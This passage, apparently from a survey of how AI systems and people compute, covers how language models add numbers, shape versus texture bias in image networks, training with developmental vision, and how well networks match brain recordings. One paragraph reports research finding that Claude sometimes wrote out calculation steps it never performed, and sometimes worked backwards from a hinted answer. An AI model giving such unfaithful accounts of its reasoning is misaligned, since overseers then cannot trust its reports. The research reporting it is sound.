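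Researchers first found such methods in small transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, trained only on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues described the rotation method in 2023, and it came to be called the Clock (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). Also in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use another method, the Pizza. If a network adds the coordinates of two points on a circle, the result generally lies at half the sum of their angles, or directly opposite. The Pizza starts from this half angle and has to recover the full one. Both methods put numbers on circles and combine their angles, but in different ways, so whether they are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how finely they are described.

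### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Language models learn from general text, so they might add in some entirely different way. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three models with 6 to 8 billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B got about four in five right, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98%. Each model represented a number partly by its position on a straight line and partly by its position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like someone climbing a spiral staircase, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. Its coordinates are the number *a* itself and, for each of the four periods *T*, the pair

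cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

That makes nine values in total, whereas GPT-J's activity at each layer consists of 4,096.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's representation of that number with the one their formula predicted for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score for the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real representation of the right number. A formula with as many terms but no circles raised the score by only 3.1. Further interventions suggested that components in layers 9 to 14 copy both helices to the position where the answer will appear, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into a token.

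The explanation of layers 14 to 18 is still partly a guess. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition formulas there, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also had less influence in the Llama model than in the other two. For some other tasks, including whole-number division, a standard statistical summary of the same size captured more of what the model used than the helix did.

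Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They examined individual units and found one that fired on subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, raising the score of every number in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular last digits or to two identical numbers. Many units each contributed a little to the answer, and none determined it alone. They called this a "bag of heuristics", meaning an unordered collection of rules of thumb.

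Llama 3 8B could do arithmetic with about 200 units per layer, 1.5% of the total, and 91% of these matched a rule a person could describe. Switching off the units for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The units also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, more units were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

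The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because the helix describes how the models represent numbers and the heuristics describe what many of the units do with them. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 could be responding to a position on the circle with period 10, and a unit that responds to sums between 150 and 180 could be responding to a position on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with a combination of simple waves, and the fitted versions kept about three quarters of the performance. However, some features in Claude, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't correspond to any simple wave. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to call the process an algorithm, but either way the models combine approximate size with exact information about remainders.

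The heuristics apply to more than one way of writing a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found a small group of units in three Llama models that was important for symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed on it in another, copying these units' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the units carry the information the model needs for the answer. It is weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because the copied activity may already contain the answer.

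### Where the circles come from

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including recent language models with different architectures and older programs that turn words into lists of numbers. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text has peaks at the same periods. The peaks are therefore poor evidence that a system has learned anything useful for arithmetic.

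Fu and colleagues explain this mathematically. A peak at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits, such as 5 and 6, have different average positions. But if the numbers that share a last digit are widely scattered, the groups overlap and the last digit is hard to recover. They therefore used a stricter test, checking whether a simple classifier could read the last digit from a network's representation of a number. A score of 0 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 100 means it was always right. They trained networks with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and changed one thing at a time.

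| Network and training | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, original text | 85 |
| Transformer, at most one number in each passage | 45 |
| Transformer, text cut into pieces of two tokens | 41 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |
| Transformer, original text, different optimizer | 72 |
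| Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to the transformer | 78 |
| LSTM, an older architecture | About 0 |

The peaks remained after every one of these changes. The useful arrangement depended on which words and other numbers appeared with each number in the text. It also depended on the architecture. The LSTM had an even larger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the last digits of numbers could not be read from it until the researchers added connections that let information bypass layers. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, mattered less, and the better of the two they tried depended on the architecture.

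Another set of networks was trained only on addition, and what they learned depended heavily on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It turned each number up to 999 into one token, so a nine-digit number became three tokens. To produce each token of a nine-digit answer, the network had to add two three-digit blocks and keep the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Networks trained on this task developed nearly perfect representations of the last digit. In three-digit addition, each number was a single token, so the network did not have to compute remainders, and what it learned varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights.

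The periods depended on the number system. Networks that learned to add in base 15 represented remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, no clean arrangement appeared, because 16 can't be split into two smaller factors that share no common divisor except 1. So networks that use periods of 2, 5 and 10 learned them from the decimal notation that people use. These controlled training experiments test how experience and architecture influence the way small networks represent numbers. They don't directly show why a much larger model such as Claude uses the paths it does.

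### Errors close to a carry

Mistakes offer another view of the method. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe work by Wen and colleagues on errors in ten-digit addition. It starts from a quantity called carry potential. If *r*₁ is the sum of the two digits in the column immediately to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

carry potential = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

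The whole-number part of the potential is the carry. For the tens column of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. For the hundreds column of 247 + 352, the potential is 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so the carry is 0 and the correct answer is 599. But if the network holds this value only approximately, a small disturbance can push it past 1, and the answer becomes 699.

Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number, and that wrong digits were often off by one. A person who adds 247 + 352 column by column never computes 0.99. No column reaches ten, so there is nothing to carry. The errors are what we would expect if the network estimates carries using a graded quantity, though errors alone can't rule out other methods.

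When Bolton and colleagues gave several small models nearly 17,000 multiplication problems, the errors didn't follow the carry pattern. When the model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model may have tracked parity more reliably than the exact digit, as circles with periods 2 and 10 would allow. The Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such tendency, and nobody looked inside the networks, so this is still a hypothesis.

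### Does a fixed number of layers favour estimates?

Architecture may explain the parallel method. Carrying is a chain of steps, and in 9,999 + 1 the carry passes through every column. A network that handled one column per layer would run out of layers on long numbers. Column addition also produces the leftmost digits last, but language models write them first, so unless they write out their working, they have to calculate all the carries before writing the first digit.

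This argument is weaker for 36 + 59, which needs only one carry. GPT-J has 28 layers and Llama 3 8B has 32, more than enough for two columns. Parallel addition can also be exact, as it is in many computer chips, which have circuits that work out several carries at once.

Networks can learn to add in parallel too. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add multi-digit numbers. It split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different methods for different positions, but it did badly on one rare type of problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) later trained a transformer for the same task and fully verified its method, including the rare cases, with no known failures. So a network with a fixed number of layers can add exactly, at least when it is trained for that purpose.

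Evidence from a general language model also points to parallel processing. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained simple classifiers to detect carries from the activity of Llama 3 8B at each layer. Carries at the units, tens and hundreds all became easier to read from about layer 14 and were almost perfectly readable by layer 19. If the model worked from right to left, the carry from the units should have become readable first. The total became readable at about the same depth as the carries. However, the model may not use these carries, which could be a by-product of an estimate of the total.

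Claude needs something like an addition table because no single unit in its architecture can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from two separate inputs. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is high enough to make it fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The weighted sums for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total, because they use the same four inputs. The unit must therefore also fire for at least one of these, although neither equals 5. The network needs an intermediate stage, which Claude's features for particular pairs of digits provide.

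The broader claim, that a fixed number of layers leads models to estimate, is plausible but untested. None of these studies trained otherwise identical language models with different numbers of layers to see whether serial carrying appeared. Training could explain the method just as well, because it rewards a correct next token however the network arrives at it, and ordinary text probably contains many more finished sums than sums worked out step by step. The tokenizer also matters. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods depend on separating numbers into digits, whereas all their models received numbers such as 226 as a single token. They warn that models that receive one digit at a time might work differently.

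### How foreign the method is to people

Claude and people add numbers in some similar ways. Both have memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, or at least a number ending in 5. Both can start from a nearby round number, as when a person rounds 59 up to 60. Judging the size of the numbers may also help people choose a method. In Ashkenazi and Najjar's example, a person adding 69 and 71 might notice that both are close to 70 and so round one up and the other down.

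People and models also represent numbers in similar ways. In decimal notation, the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the tens digit every hundred, so Kantamneni and Tegmark regard written digits as a kind of helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. They compare addition using only the straight line to using a slide rule, which adds lengths and is only as accurate as its markings. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's line was so noisy that adding with it alone would have been considerably less accurate. Periodic digits may let both people and models keep a large number exact when each part of the system is imprecise.

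People and Claude combine their partial results differently. A person who works out 36 + 60 = 96 has an exact answer to a slightly different problem and then makes an exact correction. Claude uses its estimate of 92 only to limit the possible answers, and the last digit selects one of them. Claude never adds to or subtracts from the estimate. People can do something similar on a multiple-choice question, by choosing the only option that is about the right size and ends in the right digit, but hardly any of the students' reported strategies resembled this.

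In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the main difference is that models use several dissimilar mechanisms at the same time. The students described one sequence of steps per problem, but people can report only the steps they are aware of. The brain may also estimate the total in the background, and no one has intervened in a person's mental arithmetic as precisely as researchers did in Claude's. It is safest to say that Claude's individual methods are familiar from human arithmetic, but the way it combines them probably is not.

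### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out its working can carry the way schools teach. It writes 6 + 9 = 15, records the carry, and uses the written 1 when it adds the tens, 3 and 5. It can also start with the units and put the digits in their normal order at the end. The text holds the intermediate results, as paper does for a person. Each small sum still depends on the model's internal method, so Claude might look up 6 + 9 in the same table as before.

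Writing out the steps can therefore make the textbook explanation true, but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic found examples of both cases in Claude. When the model wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included a feature for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead there. Bolton and colleagues note that language models now often use a separate tool for large calculations, in which case the tool determines how the arithmetic is done.

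## Recognising objects by shape or by texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and the texture of its fur. A person and an image classifier may both call it a cat, but we can't tell from their answers whether each relied on shape or texture. To find out, researchers use pictures in which the shape and texture belong to different objects.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

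The classic example of a conflict between shape and texture is a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People generally see a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its three most likely answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using style transfer, in which a program redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The objects came from 16 categories, such as cats, cars and clocks. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing by the brain, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

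Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all the answers that match either the shape or the texture. With invented answers to 100 images, the calculation looks like this:

| | Matches the shape | Matches the texture | Matches neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72 | 3 | 25 | 72/75 = 0.96 |
| Network A | 14 | 50 | 36 | 14/64 = 0.22 |
| Network B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
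| Network C | 8 | 2 | 90 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The person has the same shape bias as the real adults (0.96), and network A has the same shape bias as the real ResNet-50 (0.22). Three other real networks scored between 0.17 and 0.43. Networks B and C, which follow an example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), have the same shape bias as each other, but network C recognises hardly anything. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

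The images also have faults. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the shapes and textures, their answers agreed fairly well for shapes (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for textures (0.29). People may have preferred shape partly because the textures were hard to name. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues add in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged shape answers. The texture also covered the background, so the networks had more texture than shape to work with.

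### Why networks rely on texture

Texture is often enough to classify a photograph. ImageNet, the standard training collection, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its five most likely answers 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The patch network's score fell to 10% on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn pictures reached a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.22 after training on the original photographs.

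Training also affects whether a network relies on texture or shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) traced the bias mainly to the training objective and to augmentation (altering the training pictures, for example by blurring or cropping them), and found that architecture mattered less. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative networks, which learn what images look like, as leaning much more towards shape than classifiers, most of which learn only to assign labels. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks that learned with guidance from language also shifted from texture towards shape. In simulations reported in *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), networks moved from colour to shape if they saw the same object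 from many viewpoints, as a child does by moving around.

Texture may not be the best name for what the older networks used. Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their original accuracy networks and people kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut the image into 9 squares and shuffled them, but only 28% with 36 squares, which also broke up small parts such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% with 36 squares. The researchers conclude that the network depended mostly on local shape. However, shuffling also creates edges unlike any in the training pictures, which may have caused some of the drop. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training method kept 62% with 36 squares, which again suggests that training explains much of the difference.

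Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, fall between the older classifiers and people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found shape biases between 0.53 and 0.74 when models from 2023 and 2024 chose from a list of objects. Rewording the question could move the score as low as 0.49 or as high as 0.72 with little effect on accuracy. A trained model can therefore hold information about both shape and texture, and the wording of the question influences which one it uses to answer.

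### Failing on the same images

Error consistency measures whether two systems fail on the same images more often than their accuracies predict. Simple agreement would be misleading. Two systems that are each right 95% of the time must be both right or both wrong on at least 90% of images, as Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, point out, even if they never fail on the same image. Error consistency therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

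κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two systems each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, an agreement of 0.68. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, their observed agreement is 0.84, and their error consistency is κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate systems, a κ of 0.5 is what would result if one system copied the other on half the images and worked independently on the rest. If the accuracies differ greatly, κ cannot be high.

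Geirhos and Meding (2020) found in *Beyond accuracy* that image networks were very consistent with one another, whatever their architecture, but that their consistency with people was little above chance. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed results from 52 networks and confirmed that people were more consistent with one another than with the networks. They also found that many of the differences between networks were too small to trust, and recommended using at least 1,000 images.

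Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and adolescents and found that the ability to recognise distorted images was essentially in place by age five. According to the study's 2022 preprint, children failed on the same noisy images as adults, while networks failed on different ones.

Some recent models come closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on identifying 80 black silhouettes. Silhouettes have no texture, so the test doesn't measure shape bias. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the ten people in the comparison group, but only four of those were also as consistent with people as people were with one another (0.49). Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent with people, at 0.59. Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate but much less consistent with people,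 at 0.33. Eighty images are too few to rank models precisely, and the people saw each silhouette for only 0.3 seconds. Still, the results suggest that current models can make human-like errors, but that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make their errors more human-like.

### Training a network with a child's eyesight

Children don't learn to see from photographs redrawn as paintings, so *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more natural possible cause of shape-based recognition, the gradual development of eyesight. Newborns see blurrily, with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. The researchers collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training images, heavily at first and then less and less. A control network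 with the same ResNet-50 architecture was trained on the undegraded images. All the tests used clear images.

To imitate a newborn's acuity of 20/600 (seeing at 20 feet what an adult sees at 600), the program applied a blur 4 pixels wide to an image 100 pixels across. At adult acuity the blur was about 0.1 pixels wide. The colours began as greys and gradually became full. For contrast, the program split each image into wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and deleted the ones that were too weak for the simulated age. In the early years the cut-off was

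*T* = β · (1 − *C*) · *P*

where *P* is the power of the strongest wave in the image and *C* is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. With β at one ten-thousandth, a typical setting, and *C* at 0.5, every wave with less than a twenty-thousandth of the strongest wave's power disappeared.

The main results come from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The control network had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63% of test images correctly. A network that went through one month of visual development with each pass through the training images reached a shape bias of 0.90, about the same as a four-year-old's and below the adult figure of roughly 0.96. At two months per pass, with a slightly different contrast setting, shape bias was 0.83 and accuracy was 4.3 percentage points lower than the control's. At four months per pass, shape bias was 0.70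 and accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than the control's. Shape bias could therefore roughly double without any loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell when shape bias rose further.

These scores depend on the researchers' choice of settings as well as on the measurements of human eyesight. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a smaller image collection and chose three that balanced shape bias and accuracy differently. They then applied these three to ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, and the balanced version to eight other architectures. Shape bias rose every time, so the effect is general, though its size depends on the settings.

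To find out whether the order of experience mattered, the researchers trained another network with the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, its shape bias stayed well below that of the network trained in the natural order. The naturally ordered network had developed a strong shape bias by about 20 simulated months, close to the age of two at which children show one. It largely kept that bias even though it spent the later part of its training on clear images, which should have favoured texture.

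Earlier studies concentrated on blur. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) gives the usual reason, that blur removes fine texture and pushes a network towards overall shape. But when Lu and colleagues separated the three changes, blur alone gave a shape bias of only 0.41, and blur with colour gave 0.44. Contrast alone gave 0.73, compared with 0.85 for all three together. Their explanation is that blur leaves faint, broad patterns that carry little information about shape. The contrast filter removes these and keeps the strong patterns that outline the object.

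Each of these combinations was trained only once, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 means little, but the difference between 0.41 and 0.73 is hard to dismiss. The filter only roughly imitates an infant's vision, but smoother versions gave similar results, so its sharp cut-off is less likely to have produced the effect.

### Does early vision have the same effect in children?

The experiment shows that what a network sees, and when, can cause it to prefer shape. It doesn't show that children prefer shape for the same reason, because networks also come to prefer shape after seeing objects from many viewpoints, and children see objects that way too. Hardware and experience are also hard to separate in a child, because the hardware limits of immature eyes and an immature brain affect learning by changing what the child experiences.

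Other training experiments support the general idea. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) also found that a network relied more on overall shape when its inputs were ordered as in development (*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*). They relate this to "adaptive initial degradation", the hypothesis that poor early senses help later learning. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), networks trained on continuous video that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp performed better on corrupted images.

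The closest human evidence comes from people born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye until surgeons remove them. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* reports that even people treated as early as four months after birth have shown a permanent weakness in judging the spacing between facial features. That skill normally takes until adolescence to mature, so a short gap in early vision can have effects many years later. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* reports that people whose cataracts developed later in childhood tend to do better, which suggests that timing matters.

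Lu and colleagues suggest that these patients missed part of the slow improvement in vision that other children go through. But a dense cataract deprives a baby of nearly all detail, so the harm could come from missing vision itself rather than a useful period of poor vision. The weakness is also narrow, since one group of patients described in *Global processing in amblyopia* had trouble with the spacing of features in human faces but was as sensitive as other people to spacing in houses and monkey faces. A general failure to learn shape should have affected all three. The cataract evidence shows that early vision has lasting effects, but it only weakly supports this explanation of shape bias.

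### Hidden shapes, distortions and adversarial images

If the developmental training taught the network to use shape, the training should also help with pictures that have no conflicting texture. Lu and colleagues tested this on 6,874 images in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a city, together form the shape of an object. The network with the strongest shape bias identified the hidden object in 36% of them, compared with 9% for the control. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred photographs identified only 14%, although such networks do well on the cue-conflict test.

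GPT-4o scored 15% on the hidden shapes and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21%. The prompt given in the paper's methods asked these models to choose one of 1,000 ImageNet labels and didn't mention a hidden shape, so they could have recognised the shape and still named the scene.

The developmental network also coped better with damaged images. The researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, rain and heavy compression. At high severity, the network with balanced settings was about twice as accurate as the control on noise, blur and difficult weather, and three to four times as accurate on image-quality problems. Because it had trained on blurred images, its advantage on rain and snow is better evidence that it had learned something general than its advantage on blur.

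Adversarial images are a harder test. They contain small changes, often invisible to people, that someone has calculated to make a network fail. The calculation resembles the one used in training, but the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image *x* to increase the error *L*. The simplest version makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the error:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

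At the strongest setting tested, this attack reduced accuracy to 17% for the control network and 40% for the developmental network. A stronger attack, which repeats the calculation in small steps, reduced accuracy to 11% and 39%. With ε at 0.001, no pixel changed by more than about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The developmental network was much more resistant than the control, but it still misclassified most of the altered images.

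The standard defence against images altered to fool a network is adversarial training, which means training the network on such images. This worked well against related attacks, but the developmental network was about twice as accurate under one kind of strong random noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time to train.

### Human-like scores and human-like strategies

A network could reach a high shape bias by recognising small pieces of outline without representing how they fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both pictures contain the same local detail, so a network must use the arrangement to identify both correctly.

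Training on style-transferred photographs and adversarial training both greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Two networks that were each about 75% accurate on ImageNet got 24% and 78% of the anagram pairs right. The higher-scoring one had learned from images paired with text. The best networks approached human performance.

The researchers also altered DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels and did well on the anagrams. Like other vision transformers, it divides an image into patches and passes information between them. In the middle layers, limiting this exchange to neighbouring patches sharply reduced the anagram score, while limiting it to distant patches made little difference. DINOv2 therefore uses relations between distant parts of an object. People also recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts, but this doesn't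 show that the brain combines them in the same way.

Lu and colleagues' network found hidden shapes far more often than the network trained on style-transferred photographs, so its high shape bias probably reflects more than a weakened response to texture. However, they did not test their network on anagrams or measure its error consistency with people. Its preference for shape is close to a child's, but it is not yet known whether it recognises shapes the way a child does.

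## Object recognition in the brain and in the network

A network and a person can give the same answers about pictures, and even make similar mistakes, while representing the pictures differently. Neuroscientists look for such differences by comparing the activity of a network's units with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Much of this work uses macaque monkeys, because researchers can implant electrodes in their brains. In both monkeys and people, signals from the eye pass along the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that ends in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Researchers can tell which object the animal is looking at from a weighted sum of the activity of enough IT cells.

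### Predicting brain cells from network units

To compare a network with IT, researchers show a monkey a set of images and record how strongly the cells near each electrode respond. They run the same images through the network and record the activity of its units. No unit is the counterpart of a particular cell, so they predict each cell's response from a weighted sum of many units:

predicted response to image *x* = *b* + *w*₁ · *u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂ · *u*₂(*x*) + …

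Here *u*₁(*x*) is the activity of the first unit when the network processes image *x*. A program chooses the constant *b* and the weights to fit the responses to some of the images, then uses the fitted formula to predict the responses to the rest. Testing on images left out of the fit is essential, because a formula with thousands of adjustable weights can reproduce almost any set of responses it was fitted to.

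The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses to the new images. Its square is the share of the variance that the network explains, so a correlation of 0.7 means the network explains 49%. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, averages each response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears and takes the median correlation over all cells, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019). Cells respond a little differently to the same image each time, so researchers usually average over repeated showings and correct for the remaining noise.

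The first results were encouraging. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted the cells' responses better. The network's last layer best predicted responses in IT, and the layer before it best predicted responses in V4, an earlier area of the ventral stream (*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, 2020). *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) reported that a simple classifier could identify objects about as well from a network's units as from a sample of IT recordings. Katharina Dobs, a psychology researcher, told The Transmitter that no earlier models had been able to predict how brain cells respond.

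Yamins and colleagues' network was trained only to classify objects, yet it predicted the cells' responses better than a network trained directly to predict them. This suggested that any system that recognises objects well might have to represent them much as the brain does. If so, better AI could also give neuroscientists better models of the brain.

### The match peaks and then declines

That expectation held for several years. But in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks' Brain-Score results with their ImageNet accuracy and found that the trend had reversed. The best match with IT improved until accuracy reached about 70%, where it explained about half of the variance. Among more accurate networks, the match got worse.

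Developers submit networks to Brain-Score under pseudonyms, often without saying how they trained them. Linsley and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from a public library, using recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of the same scenes. On a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels for an image, 111 networks were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. The match with IT again rose and then fell. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

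The researchers then looked for features of the networks that could explain the match. Among the less accurate networks, the match improved with accuracy and training set size. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features they checked, including the number of layers, the type of architecture and the variety of the training data, was reliably related to the match. The networks differ in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot identify why the match declined.

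### Which parts of a picture matter

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the most accurate networks use features that people don't. To find out which features people use, they made an online game called ClickMe, in which players teach a computer "student" to recognise an object by highlighting the most informative parts of a picture. Different players highlighted much the same parts, and these parts helped people recognise the object more than the parts that catch the eye did.

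Researchers can calculate a similar map for a network. If *s* is the network's score for the category it chose, the importance of pixel *i* is the size of ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps most closely, capturing about half of the variation in them. The match dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which relied more on background textures, watermarks and printed labels.

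This comparison doesn't fit weights to brain recordings, so the decline in the match with IT is less likely to be a side effect of the fitting method. But players mark what they believe is important, which may not be what their visual system uses, and the calculation covers only the effect of very small changes to a pixel.

The group also tested whether networks could learn to use the same parts of a picture as people. Their method, called harmonisation, adds a second term to the training error. In outline,

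error = classification error + λ · (difference between the network's map and the human map)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. A vision transformer trained in this way concentrated on the objects, while an ordinary one often gave weight to backgrounds and watermarks. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), the group reported that harmonised networks also predicted IT cells in two monkeys significantly better than the best ordinary network did.

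Harmonisation is a controlled test of experience, and it shows that these architectures can learn features closer to the brain's than those they learn from ordinary training on labelled photographs. But the human maps give the network the result of human learning directly, so the experiment can't show how people came to use those features. Linsley and colleagues would like networks to learn from experience more like a child's, as in the training with gradually improving eyesight.

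### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can predict the brain well and still contain a great deal that the brain lacks, because the weighted sum can give any unneeded unit a weight of zero. Suppose one brain cell responds to dogs, and a network has one unit for dogs and another for grass:

| Image | Brain cell | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog on sand | 1 | 2 | 0 |
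| Car on grass | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Car on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell's response equals half of unit A's activity, so the network explains 100% of the cell's variance. The cell predicts unit A perfectly but does not predict unit B at all, so on average it explains only 50% of the variance in the network's units.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) ran the comparison in both directions in *Reverse Predictivity*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds. They also used another 300 images showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

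Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex responses often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. As a control, the researchers predicted one monkey's cells from another's. This worked equally well in both directions, so the method doesn't produce an asymmetry when it compares two brains.

The control does not rule out poor sampling as an explanation. Researchers can read every unit in a network but only a small sample of the cells in IT, and the unrecorded cells might carry the missing information. Comparing two monkeys with similarly small samples would give symmetrical results either way. However, the units that IT could predict were also better at predicting behaviour, which is hard to explain if poor sampling was the only reason the others were unpredictable. Kar concludes that AI systems solve visual tasks partly with internal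 strategies that the brain may not use. To show that a network relies on the units that IT could not predict, researchers would also need an intervention, such as switching those units off and measuring the loss of accuracy.

Some changes to a network improve predictions of the brain from the network but worsen predictions of the network from the brain. In *CIAN Seminars*, Dodaro (2026) reports from a talk by Muzellec that larger networks and training on a single task had this effect, while training on several meaningful tasks improved predictions in both directions.

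Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a ResNet-50's activity was spread over different dimensions, meaning independent patterns of variation. They added a term to the training error that pushed the variance of the *i*-th largest dimension towards a chosen curve:

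variance of dimension *i* ∝ 1/*i*^α

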